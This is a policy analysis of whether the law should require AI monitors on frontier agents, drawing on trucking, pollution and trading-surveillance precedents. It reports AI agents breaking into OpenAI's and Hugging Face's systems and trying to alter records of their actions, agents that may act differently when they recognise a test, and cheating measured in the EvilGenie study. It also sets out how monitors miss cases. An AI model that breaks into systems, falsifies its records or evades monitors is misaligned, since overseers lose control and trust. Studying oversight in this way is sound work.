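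The leading developers already monitor their agents out of self-interest, which is the obvious objection to requiring it by law. In July the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The company then paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that type. These are serious setbacks for a company racing its competitors, and a working monitor might have prevented most of them.

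OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule much like one a legislature might pass. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at or above a certain capability level can use tools during training or evaluation. For its most capable class of models, the rule covers any use with tools. This goes further than any statute does, and the company adopted it within weeks.

A company can quickly drop a rule it sets for itself. Supporters of a requirement point to Anthropic, which had promised to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches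 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if only careful developers paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The comparison with monitoring is imperfect, because a company that stops training can lose its place in the market, while running a monitor takes some computing power and some staff time spent on false alarms. A developer that breaks a promise to stop training may still be willing to keep a promise to monitor. The case is better evidence that public commitments last only as long as a company finds them tolerable, and monitoring may become harder to tolerate as the number of agents and the computing bill grow.

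Voluntary outside scrutiny is fragile for similar reasons. METR let each of the four companies withdraw from its assessment without public notice at any point before the company approved the use of its confidential information. A company with weak monitoring could therefore have left without the public knowing. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted their requests to remove material.

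However, the gap in July seems to have come from misjudging where the danger was, not from skimping. OpenAI had already paid for monitors elsewhere, and it deliberately ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do. Lawmakers could easily have made the same mistake. If they had written a monitoring duty in June 2026 based on what the leading companies then did, it would probably have covered coding agents and left out evaluations.

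A requirement would therefore add least at companies that already monitor widely, as long as they continue to do so. It would add more at developers whose practices no outsider has examined, and it would assure careful companies that their rivals bear the same burden. Amodei uses this reasoning when he asks governments to make other developers match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access.

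### Prescribing the means or the result

Even if developers would do too little on their own, it doesn't follow that the law should name a tool. Scholars of regulation have long compared rules that prescribe a means with rules that prescribe a result. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-author Menzies summarise a report on the subject in The Regulatory Review. The US pipeline safety regulator had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to design rules against rare but very harmful accidents. The resulting report sorts rules by whether they specify a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a risk or the risk as a whole. Here is how hypothetical rules for AI agents would fit that scheme:

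| | One contributor to the risk | The risk as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Run an AI monitor on every agent session | Write, follow and update a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| End | Detect any unauthorised access by an agent within an hour | Cause no catastrophe, with penalties for failure |

Most frontier AI laws now in force or about to take effect require a plan. A tool requirement is the type of rule critics usually call "prescriptive".

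It is hard to regulate developers by their results when the desired result is the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful developer has a 0.2% chance. The careless developer would avoid one for ten years about 82% of the time, and the careful developer about 98% of the time. A regulator who looked only at their ten-year records would usually find no catastrophe in either, even though the careless developer is ten times as likely to cause one in any given year. The records would differ only after a catastrophe had happened.

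A regulator could instead measure smaller failures, such as unauthorised access by an agent, but usually only the developer is in a position to notice them. This is the best argument for requiring a monitor in particular. Most safety equipment that a law might prescribe only reduces harm, whereas a monitor also produces the record that any outcome rule would need. Legislators have used similar reasoning to require instruments on smokestacks and in trucks.

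Opponents reply, with good reason, that a regulator can create results to measure. It could require developers to stage misbehaviour by their agents at random times and count how many cases their safeguards stop and how quickly. OpenAI is already investing in continuous tests of its isolation systems against simulated attacks. Under such a rule, a developer could use a monitor, a locked-down network, human guards or a safeguard not yet invented. Staged tests only cover misbehaviour that somebody has imagined, and an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. But a required monitor would need the same kind of testing before anyone could tell whether it worked.

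The freedom to choose matters because the best safeguard may not be a monitor. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise the company's infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. These safeguards mainly prevent misbehaviour rather than detect it, and they might cost very little. If a law required only a monitor, they would not count towards a developer's compliance.

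*The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street, sums up this position with a borrowed slogan, "Regulate performance, not process." It quotes Representative Obernolte warning against mandates that focus "on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". Obernolte later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which, in keeping with that warning, names no oversight tool.

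The two kinds of rule can still be very similar in practice. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discusses a 1988 opinion in which a court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is much like requiring headlights. Mercatus accepts the point but thinks it shows a lack of imagination, because a cheaper way to see in the dark may come along. Similarly, a duty to catch intrusions within an hour among thousands of agents currently amounts to requiring a monitor, though that may change in a few years.

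A tool requirement can freeze a method in place. If a legislature had copied OpenAI's new rule into law in the autumn of 2026, it would have required developers to monitor the chain of thought. That works only while models do their important reasoning in text that people or other models can read. If later models reason in some other way, developers would have to go on paying for a monitor that had little left to read. (The requirement might also give them a reason to keep the reasoning readable, which would be a real benefit, but it would be an odd way for a legislature to pursue it.)

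Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, arguing that fixed guardrails are ill-suited as the main way to oversee such a varied and fast-changing technology. In a chapter for an Oxford handbook (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), they also reject one-size-fits-all prescriptions for models that can perform many functions. Their objection is strongest against a rule for AI in general. A duty confined to the coding and research agents of a few large developers would cover a much less varied set of systems, though the technology changes just as fast.

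The usual alternative to prescription is a management rule, which requires a company to find its own risks and keep a system for managing them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) favours this approach, with continuous evaluation in place of one-time certification, because nobody can predict what an AI system will do with a tool invented after the certificate was issued. Coglianese and Menzies warn that management rules work well only if the company can plan competently and the regulator can check the plan. The large developers can probably plan competently, but it is much less certain that a regulator could check their plans. A regulator with few experts might find it easier to check whether a monitor is switched on than whether a hundred-page plan is sound.

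### Liability and human inspection

Liability leaves the choice of method to the developer. A company that must pay for whatever its agents break has a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution, as O'Keefe and Frazier note in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. But the victim first has to know whom to sue. For five days after the attack on it became public, Hugging Face did not know who had carried it out. It found out because OpenAI investigated an alert and came forward. A developer with no monitoring might never have discovered that its agents were responsible. Liability can also discourage monitoring if a company fears that its records will become evidence against it.

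Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and few developers are as rich. A smaller developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond what it could pay.

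Human inspection is also limited by how much people can read. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the July inquiry and needed AI to get through the transcripts. Inspectors can be very good at working out what went wrong and judging whether a company takes its duties seriously. They can't replace a monitor because they can't watch agents around the clock, but they can test one and find out who answers its alerts.

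Each of these alternatives has a gap that a monitor would help to fill, which supports requiring a monitor alongside them. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a tool requirement is better than the alternatives. A developer that complied with a monitoring law and faced no other pressure would have little reason to prevent the misbehaviour its monitor reports.

### Two ways to stop a rule from going stale

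Drafters have two main ways to impose a firm duty without fixing the method, and the EU's Code of Practice uses both. One is to require the "state of the art", so that the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without any amendment to the text. A developer still using a 2026 monitor in 2029 would be out of compliance if much better ones had become standard.

A weakness of this device is that the leading companies largely decide what the state of the art is. If a developer keeps its best monitor secret, regulators may not know what to expect of the others. If all the leading companies relaxed their monitoring at once, the standard could fall too. ARI's proposal tries to prevent this by having the government set minimum standards and review them periodically, never allowing safety margins to fall below those of the previous round. A better practice at one company could then raise the minimum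 for everybody. But this would also give each company a reason not to reveal an expensive improvement, to avoid being permanently required to use it.

The other device is an equivalence clause, which lets a developer use a different method if it works at least as well. Recital 6 of the chapter that the European Commission published concerns providers that can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient. Signatories agree that such innovations advance the state of the art and deserve consideration for wider adoption. The recital states a principle and doesn't by itself excuse anyone from a particular measure.

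Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace intrusion detection tools with something else if the substitute achieves "the respective mitigation objectives". This is more practical than requiring proof of an equal safety outcome, for which a company might have to show that its method prevents as many catastrophes as the standard one. Nobody can measure that. Under Measure 6.2, the company only has to show that its method meets a stated objective, such as detecting malicious activity on a network.

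A monitoring law could use this structure. It might require an AI monitor on every session in which a frontier model can use tools, and state the objective as detecting unauthorised actions in time to stop them. A developer that preferred another method would have to show, in tests with staged misbehaviour, that its method prevents or catches those actions at least as reliably. With the monitor as the default, regulators would know what to look for.

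Such a clause makes the case for a tool requirement much stronger, partly because it moves the rule a good way towards an outcome rule. The main remaining difference is who has to produce the evidence. Under a pure outcome rule, the regulator has to discover a failure, while under this one, a developer without a monitor has to justify that choice in advance. Putting the burden on the developer seems right for agents whose failures outsiders rarely see, but it works only if the regulator's staff can judge the evidence. If they lack the skill, they may reject every alternative to be safe, which turns the default into a strict tool requirement, or accept every alternative, which leaves no requirement.

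### The objections at full strength

Some objections apply however well the clause is written, and the most common is that it's too early for a requirement. O'Keefe and Frazier, who come from opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, collect examples of safety and privacy rules that had effects nobody planned and were difficult to undo. Quality-assurance requirements have added an estimated 23% to the price of concrete and 41% to the price of steel in nuclear plants. A working paper they cite found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. AI monitoring is a much younger field than nuclear safety or data protection. OpenAI rewrote its monitoring requirements in the summer of 2026 after discovering that they had missed an entire category of work. If a legislature had put those requirements into law that spring, it would have had to amend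 the statute.

Waiting also carries a risk. IFP, which is wary of slowing AI down, expects that if serious harm occurs before governments have prepared, the public will demand action and politicians may respond with crude measures. It cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. A modest monitoring duty passed calmly could cost the industry less than measures adopted after a disaster. This argument justifies requiring monitoring early, but not specifying the technical details early.

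Another objection is that a required tool can create false confidence. Albergotti argues that using AI to counter rogue AI got a real-world test in July and "came up short". That is too harsh a verdict on monitors, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the tests in question. But the worry about false confidence is sound, because people relax when they think a machine is checking.

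If reviewers pay less attention because they trust the tool, its benefit could disappear. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all serious bugs, and a tool catches a third of those they miss, about the share Anthropic found when it looked at past incidents. Together they catch two thirds. If the reviewers then become less careful and catch only a quarter, the tool still catches a third of the rest, but the total falls to one half, the same as without the tool. The figures for human reviewers are hypothetical. The danger is greater under a legal requirement than under a voluntary practice, because a manager can point to the law as proof that the company has done enough.

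Critics also suspect that a requirement would favour the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei consistently asks for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, including mandates for testing and auditing that the company already does. Karpf objects to letting the industry design the rules, but he thinks monitoring doesn't work without government force behind it. A requirement to use monitors would also favour Anthropic and OpenAI, which have built their own and would spend little to comply, while a newcomer would have to build or buy one. A newcomer that bought from a larger rival might have to let the rival's software read its agents' work, including its unreleased research. Limiting the requirement to the largest developers would weaken this objection, but the cost would still weigh far more on a company just above the threshold than on Anthropic.

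Privacy deserves more attention in this debate than it gets. A monitor works better the more it reads. A law requiring developers to monitor everything their models do would make them use software to examine the private conversations of more than a billion people, and keep records that thieves or governments might want. One of IFP's tests for any new policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. A legally required archive of what people ask AI systems could well fail that test.

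The EU's Code lists "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques" among its examples of monitoring methods. Metadata, such as the time and length of a session, can reveal an unusual pattern without exposing what anybody wrote. It would be much less useful for discovering that an agent had decided to deceive its user, which is why the monitors OpenAI relies on read the agent's reasoning. The conflict between privacy and monitoring is mildest for a developer's internal agents, whose users are mostly employees at work. But an internal agent that fixes a customer database may copy parts of it into the session, where the monitor will read them.

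## What monitoring requirements did in trucking, air pollution and trading

Governments began requiring automated monitoring in other industries long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured the results in two of those industries. Electronic logs made American truck drivers comply with limits on working hours much more often, but crashes did not fall. In China, automatic monitors revealed air pollution that cities had been under-reporting, but some power plants under the toughest new limits appear to have reported emissions cuts that never happened. The closest parallel to AI oversight is European securities law, which requires trading firms to run software that monitors other software, though it is more useful as an example of how to write such a requirement than as evidence that one works.

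### Electronic logs in American trucks

Federal rules limit how many hours truck drivers may work, since tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made violations easy to hide. An electronic logging device (ELD) records driving time automatically and is harder to manipulate. Since December 18, 2017, *Driver's record of duty status* (eCFR) has required trucking companies to install ELDs and make their drivers use them, and it forbids anyone to tamper with the devices.

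The rule, which independent truckers challenged in court, has exemptions that depend on the vehicle and how it is used. A driver needs no device if the truck's model year is earlier than 2000, if the driver has to keep a log on no more than 8 days in any 30, or if the driver is delivering the vehicle itself to a customer. A similar exemption covers people who deliver motor homes and recreational trailers. These drivers must still keep a log on paper or in software, according to guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking. Short-haul drivers who use time cards need neither a log nor a device. The agency also granted five-year exemptions to UPS and to trade associations for truck rental and film, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Exemptions, Waivers and Vendor Malfunction Extensions*. No exemption in the regulation depends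 on company size, so a driver who owned a single truck had to comply, as did fleets of thousands.

This rule is near the top of the five-step scale from encouragement to a required product, because companies have to choose a device from a federal list. But manufacturers could get onto the list easily. They certify their own devices without an independent test, according to Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

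The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, examined what happened. They used federal records to compare the months before the rule with a period of light enforcement and then with strict enforcement, which began on April 1, 2018. Large carriers already used the devices, so they provided a comparison: a busy year for freight, for example, should have affected them too. The table gives the main results from the researchers' own summary, MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

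| Type of carrier | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Weekly crashes, 2017 to 2018 | Weekly unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | 10.6% before the rule, 8.0% under light enforcement, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Up 11.6% | Up 43.4% |
| Carriers with two to six trucks | Fell | Up by roughly as much | Up 18.6% |
| Large carriers that own their trucks | Very few before the rule, and almost no change | Down slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount | Up 6.5% |

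Across the industry, the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect and by more than half under strict enforcement. But most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, and stricter logging stopped some of them from working illegal hours. The researchers suspect that they made up the time by speeding, changing lanes more often and following other vehicles too closely. Among owner-operators, recorded unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 a week to 356. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people respond to closer monitoring of one offence by committing another.

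The finding on hours is solid, because violations fell when the rule took effect, fell again when enforcement tightened, and fell most among the small carriers that had not been using the devices. The finding on crashes is less certain. The researchers allowed for the volume of freight, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, but their data end in September 2018, and in their summary they say only that crashes among small carriers "may have increased" relative to large ones. Balthrop went further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying that the rise in unsafe driving had probably caused more accidents. Less than a year of data could also be too little to detect a fall in crashes as small as the official forecast. Still, the data show no sign of a large safety gain from halving the worst hours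 violations.

The researchers recommend changing the limits on hours rather than dropping electronic logs. A driver for a small carrier may have to wait at a warehouse while workers load the truck, which uses up part of the legal working day. Large carriers can avoid much of this delay by leaving spare trailers at the customer's site. Electronic logs made the limits harder to evade but didn't make them any better suited to small carriers' drivers.

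Some drivers still broke the limits. Violations among owner-operators levelled off at around 5% to 6% of inspections, which the researchers attributed to how rarely inspectors stop any given truck. Since then, some drivers have used the devices themselves to cheat. Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* reports that on November 12, 2026, the FMCSA removed 121 devices from its list and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Officials had found suppliers that would erase driving time when a driver phoned a support line, and others that uploaded a false log while an inspector was checking the truck. A Department of Transportation video shows a driver making one call and getting 14 more hours on the clock within seconds. Some logs implied speeds of up to 130 miles per hour. The regulator blames self-certification, which let companies register bad devices and re-register them after a ban.

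The agency had already revoked 60 devices earlier in 2026 (Land Line, *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list*, 2026) and 38 in 2025 (Gallagher, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026). Many brands run on the same software, so revoking one can leave near-identical devices on sale. Carriers that lose a device have 60 days to replace it, and in the meantime their drivers may go back to the paper logs that the rule was meant to replace.

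The fraud also makes it harder to tell how many drivers obey the limits. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* notes that fabricated logs are hard to detect at the roadside, and an inspector who misses one will count its driver as compliant. Nobody knows how common fabrication was in 2018, but violation rates based on the logs are probably too low. According to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, the main trucking association now wants the regulator to run automated checks for signs of fraud, such as impossible distances, and have people examine whatever the software flags.

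### Pollution monitors in China

In 2007, China's environment ministry required certain plants, mostly heavy polluters, to install instruments that continuously measure their chimney emissions. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms also had to upload hourly readings to public websites. The requirement had large gaps. Many smaller power plants still had no monitor in 2016, and a plant with a monitor might not have one on every boiler.

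On July 1, 2014, stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal plants in China. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that average readings at 256 plants in four provinces fell by 13.9% after the deadline.

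Those readings came from the plants' own monitors, so the researchers compared them with measurements from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not alter. A satellite can't easily separate one chimney's emissions from its neighbours', so they focused on 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

In the regions with the milder limit, the monitors showed a fall of 32.5% and the satellite one of 20.8%. When the researchers kept only the most isolated plants there, both figures came to about 27%, which suggests that nearby sources explained much of the earlier gap. In the regions with the toughest limit, the monitors showed a fall of 51% and the satellite showed practically no change. (The paper calculates these falls on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large ones. In ordinary terms, the 51% is about 40%.)

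Either falsified readings or a shift of work to dirtier boilers without monitors would explain the mismatch. Karplus and colleagues found another suggestive pattern in the regions with the toughest rules. Plants there sometimes stopped supplying data, for 19 days on average, while reporting that their pollution controls were not working properly. When the data resumed, the plants' reported compliance was much better than before. The researchers found no sign that extra pollution from nearby factories had cancelled out a real improvement.

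They conclude that manipulation is plausible but far from universal, which seems about right. Only 190 of the 901 monthly observations in the comparison came from the toughest regions, so the result depends on a small number of plants. Many plants in those regions also reported exceeding the limit. The share of hours in which plants met the limit fell from 100% to about half when the stricter limit took effect, and a manager trying to deceive regulators would be unlikely to report such figures. The monitors recorded a lot of noncompliance even where some of their readings were doubtful. Plants still had an incentive to falsify data, though, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

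A separate Chinese reform automated air pollution monitoring, on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. This method, called regression discontinuity, works because there is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city changes its instruments. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

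Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held up under different ways of accounting for the weather. An independent measure of haze showed no jump across the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it, so the air had not become dirtier. Cities had been reporting too little pollution, and automation largely removed their control over the reporting. In response to the more accurate figures, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and for air filters by 28%, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because the old numbers were wrong.

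Automation therefore reduced manipulation of the city figures, but the readings from some power plants remained suspect. This is probably because the plants still controlled the instruments, or at least decided which boilers to run and when to stop sending data. They also faced penalties for bad readings.

### Surveillance of trading algorithms in Europe

Software decides when to place and cancel orders in much of the trading on European markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets the EU's rules for firms that trade this way. Since January 3, 2018, its Article 13 has required each firm to maintain an "automated surveillance system" that looks for signs of market manipulation, such as orders placed to move a price and never meant to be completed. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU, and the British text is in *Chapter II Resilience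 of Trading Systems* (2020).

The surveillance must cover all the firm's trading and every order it submits, including trades by clients who use its systems. It must also be able to replay past orders, so an investigator can see how a suspicious pattern developed. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if part of the process is manual. The firm then checks each suspicious pattern against its other trading. Staff pass anything that may break the rules to the compliance department, which decides whether to report it to the exchange or the authorities.

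Next-day alerts would be too slow for an algorithm that is malfunctioning and disrupting the market. Under Article 16 of the same regulation, the trader in charge must monitor algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder whenever the firm is sending orders (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, reproduced by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator). The regulation thus sets a different deadline for each kind of harm, which the monitoring duties in frontier AI laws have so far not done. An AI law could similarly require an immediate check for an agent that is breaking into another computer system, and allow a day to detect a slow pattern of deception across many sessions.

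Article 13 has no exemption for small firms. It requires a system designed with regard to "the nature, scale and complexity" of the firm's trading, so a small firm may run a simpler system but must still have one. The article doesn't specify which product to buy or whether it must use AI, so it belongs on the fourth step of the scale, a required kind of tool.

A firm may hire another company to detect suspicious trades. Under a related EU regulation, also in the FCA's handbook, the firm remains fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to judge the quality of the service. A similar clause would suit AI developers that buy a monitor, since otherwise a developer could blame its supplier when the monitor failed to raise an alert.

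The article requires the firm to review its system at least once a year, including its ability to "minimise the generation of false positive and false negative surveillance alerts", but sets no minimum accuracy. The annual review is sensible because surveillance software makes both kinds of error, and settings that worked last year may not suit this year's trading. But minimising false positives conflicts with minimising false negatives, as it did for OpenAI's code reviewer, and the article leaves each firm to decide how to balance the two.

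The amount of manipulation the rule has prevented is much harder to measure than the amount of sulphur dioxide a plant emits. There is no independent count of manipulative trades comparable to satellite measurements of pollution, and the number of suspicious trades that firms report is ambiguous. It could rise because manipulation has become more common, because the software has improved, or because nervous compliance departments report everything. Regulators have fined firms whose systems were missing or faulty, but those fines don't show how often a working system catches or deters a manipulator.

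### What carries over to AI agents

A truck's log records facts, such as whether the truck was moving at 3 p.m., that an inspector can often check against a fuel receipt or toll record. Sulphur dioxide also has a true concentration, even when it is hard to measure. Monitoring AI agents requires judging whether a series of actions is deceptive or goes beyond what the agent's instructions allowed, and two competent engineers reading the same session might disagree. A regulator can test a logging device against a clock and a known route, but people must agree on which sessions were harmful before they can test an AI monitor.

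Trading surveillance is the best guide because it has the same difficulty. It too looks for signs of misconduct and passes them to a person. But its data is much more structured. An order has a price, a quantity and a time, whereas an agent's session may mix code, commands and pages of reasoning. Trading software also doesn't usually try to deceive the surveillance system unless a person designed it to, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter the records of their actions.

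Some features of AI monitoring are as easy to measure as driving time. A law could specify what share of agent sessions a monitor must cover and how soon a person must look at an alert. The trucking evidence suggests that most companies would improve on such measures, especially once penalties began, but that legislators should not mistake that improvement for safety. A developer could raise its coverage from 60% of sessions to 100%, have a person look at every alert within 30 minutes, and comply fully with such a law even if its agents did as much damage as before.

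Displacement could happen in AI companies too. Staff who must clear each alert within half an hour may start dismissing the difficult ones, much as drivers with fewer hours drove faster. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed some correct warnings even though they had no legal deadline to meet. A team in a hurry might also move its work into a category that the law doesn't cover, as Chinese plants may have done with their unmonitored boilers. If the law covered coding agents but not tests of hacking ability, developers would have a small reason to label more of their work as testing.

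There is good reason to expect an AI monitor to prevent more harm than a truck log. The log just records hours, and long hours are only one cause of crashes, so a rule can fully succeed at limiting hours yet barely change the number of crashes. An agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system is itself the harm, or at least the start of it, so a monitor that blocks the entry prevents harm. The comparison with trucking is therefore most apt for AI monitors that review sessions afterwards, and weakest for those that can stop an agent before it acts.

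Regulators should keep the Chinese cities in mind when they read the first figures under a monitoring law. Reported pollution there rose by 35% although the air was no dirtier. Reported AI incidents would probably also rise if developers had to look for them, and a regulator or newspaper could easily conclude that the law had failed or that the most diligent company was the most dangerous. A developer that expected punishment for every incident its monitor found would be in much the same position as the power plants under the toughest limit.

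Karplus and colleagues could question the plants' figures only because a satellite measured the same pollution independently. Outsiders have no equivalent check on AI agents, apart from victims who notice a break-in. An outside evaluator could provide something closer to one by reading a random sample of raw sessions and comparing the results with the developer's alerts, provided the evaluator chose the sample and the developer could not edit it.

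The trucking requirement improved compliance almost entirely among small firms, because large carriers already had the devices. Frontier AI laws cover only the largest developers, which are the most likely to have monitors already, so a monitoring requirement with the same scope might change little.

Legislators who want to know whether a monitoring law works need to plan how to measure its effects before it begins. Scott and colleagues could study the truck rule because federal agencies had counted violations and crashes separately before and after it took effect. Greenstone and colleagues could isolate the effect of automation because Chinese cities automated on different dates. Legislators could copy both features in an AI law by collecting incident counts for a year before the duty begins, then applying the duty to coding agents first and to evaluations and training runs later. The results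 would still be much less precise than those from China, because only a few companies would be under the duty and the worst incidents are rare.

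## How accurate a required tool must be

A monitor can be well worth running even if 99 of every 100 alerts it raises are false. Such a high share of false alerts is to be expected when the behaviour it looks for is rare, as serious misconduct by AI agents probably is. How accurate a required tool must be therefore depends on how common the problem is and on what happens after an alert. A false alert that takes a reviewer ten minutes to check is much easier to tolerate than one that stops a day's work. The best-known recent tests of AI judgement measured other things, so they don't settle whether any monitor is good enough.

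### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A tool that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can flag a harmless case, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. A reviewer can't tell from these rates alone how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on the share of all cases that are harmful.

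A tool that screens AI models to see whether a law covers them can be right about 99% of the models and still be wrong in half of its flags, if the law covers few of them. A model clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lets a tool wrongly flag at most 1% of the models outside the law and miss at most 1% of those inside it. As an illustration, suppose a regulator runs a tool with exactly those error rates on 1,000 models, and the law covers 10 of them. On average, the tool correctly flags 9.9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 9.9 of the other 990, so half of its flags are wrong. If the law covered 500 of the 1,000 models, the same tool would on average flag 495 correctly and 5 wrongly, and 99% of its flags would be right.

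The general formula is short. If p is the share of cases that are harmful, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on the ratio of f to p. If only one case in 100,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% is poor, because the tool would wrongly flag about 100 harmless cases for every harmful one.

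A monitor watching a large developer's agents is in roughly that situation. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agents run a million sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and that the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Monitor stays silent | 1 | About 998,990 |

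Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes people about 168 hours a day, which is the work of 21 full-time reviewers, or about 29 if they take weekends off. A large developer can afford that. Reading every session would take about 20,800 people.

It is fairer to compare this with what the same 21 people could do without the monitor. If they picked sessions at random, they would read about 1,000 a day and come across a harmful one roughly every 100 days. With the monitor, they see nine a day. They still spend 99% of their time on harmless sessions, but they find about 900 times as many harmful ones, provided they recognise them.

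Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all cases a tool gets right, is a bad legal standard for rare events. The monitor above gets 99.9% of sessions right. A program that never raised an alert would get 99.999% right, missing only the 10 harmful ones. Under a statute that required 99.99% accuracy, the monitor would fail and the program that never raised an alert would pass.

The statute needs to define even the technical terms. Marino and Lane use "false positive" for a case where their Inspector, the program that judges whether an AI system complies with the law, passes a non-compliant system. Engineers who build monitors would call that a false negative. Marino and Lane consider it the worse mistake because it leaves the violation in place, while the opposite mistake only causes unnecessary repairs.

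The same ranking makes sense for a monitor that alerts a person, but less sense for one that acts on its own. With the numbers above, a monitor that ended every session it flagged would stop about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day to prevent nine harmful ones. That trade-off might be acceptable for an agent about to enter somebody else's computer system, but it would be hard to defend for an agent fixing a spreadsheet.

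Developers can reduce false alarms by adding a second check, as OpenAI does with its layered monitors. Suppose the second check clears 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers then get about 59 alerts a day, or ten hours' work, instead of 1,009. But the whole system now misses 14.5% of harmful sessions, up from 10%. A legal limit on misses should therefore apply to the whole system. Otherwise, a developer could report the low miss rate of its first layer while a later layer discarded the true alerts.

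### What recent tests of AI judgement measured

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of a monitor. The study gave AI agents programming problems in which cheating was easy, and compared several ways of detecting it, including an AI judge, with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, which is encouraging evidence that an AI can recognise at least one kind of misconduct by another AI. But a regulator would worry most about the ambiguous cases. The study also provides little evidence about a monitor's false alarms in a million mostly honest sessions, because its agents worked on small programming problems with many chances to cheat.

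Judging well is harder when no clear answer exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only the researchers' strong preferences. The final benchmark has 92 pairs with a clear gap in quality, and the team estimates that researchers agree on these 77% of the time.

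The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, and chance could explain almost all the other models' scores. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other work doesn't guarantee good judgement of this kind.

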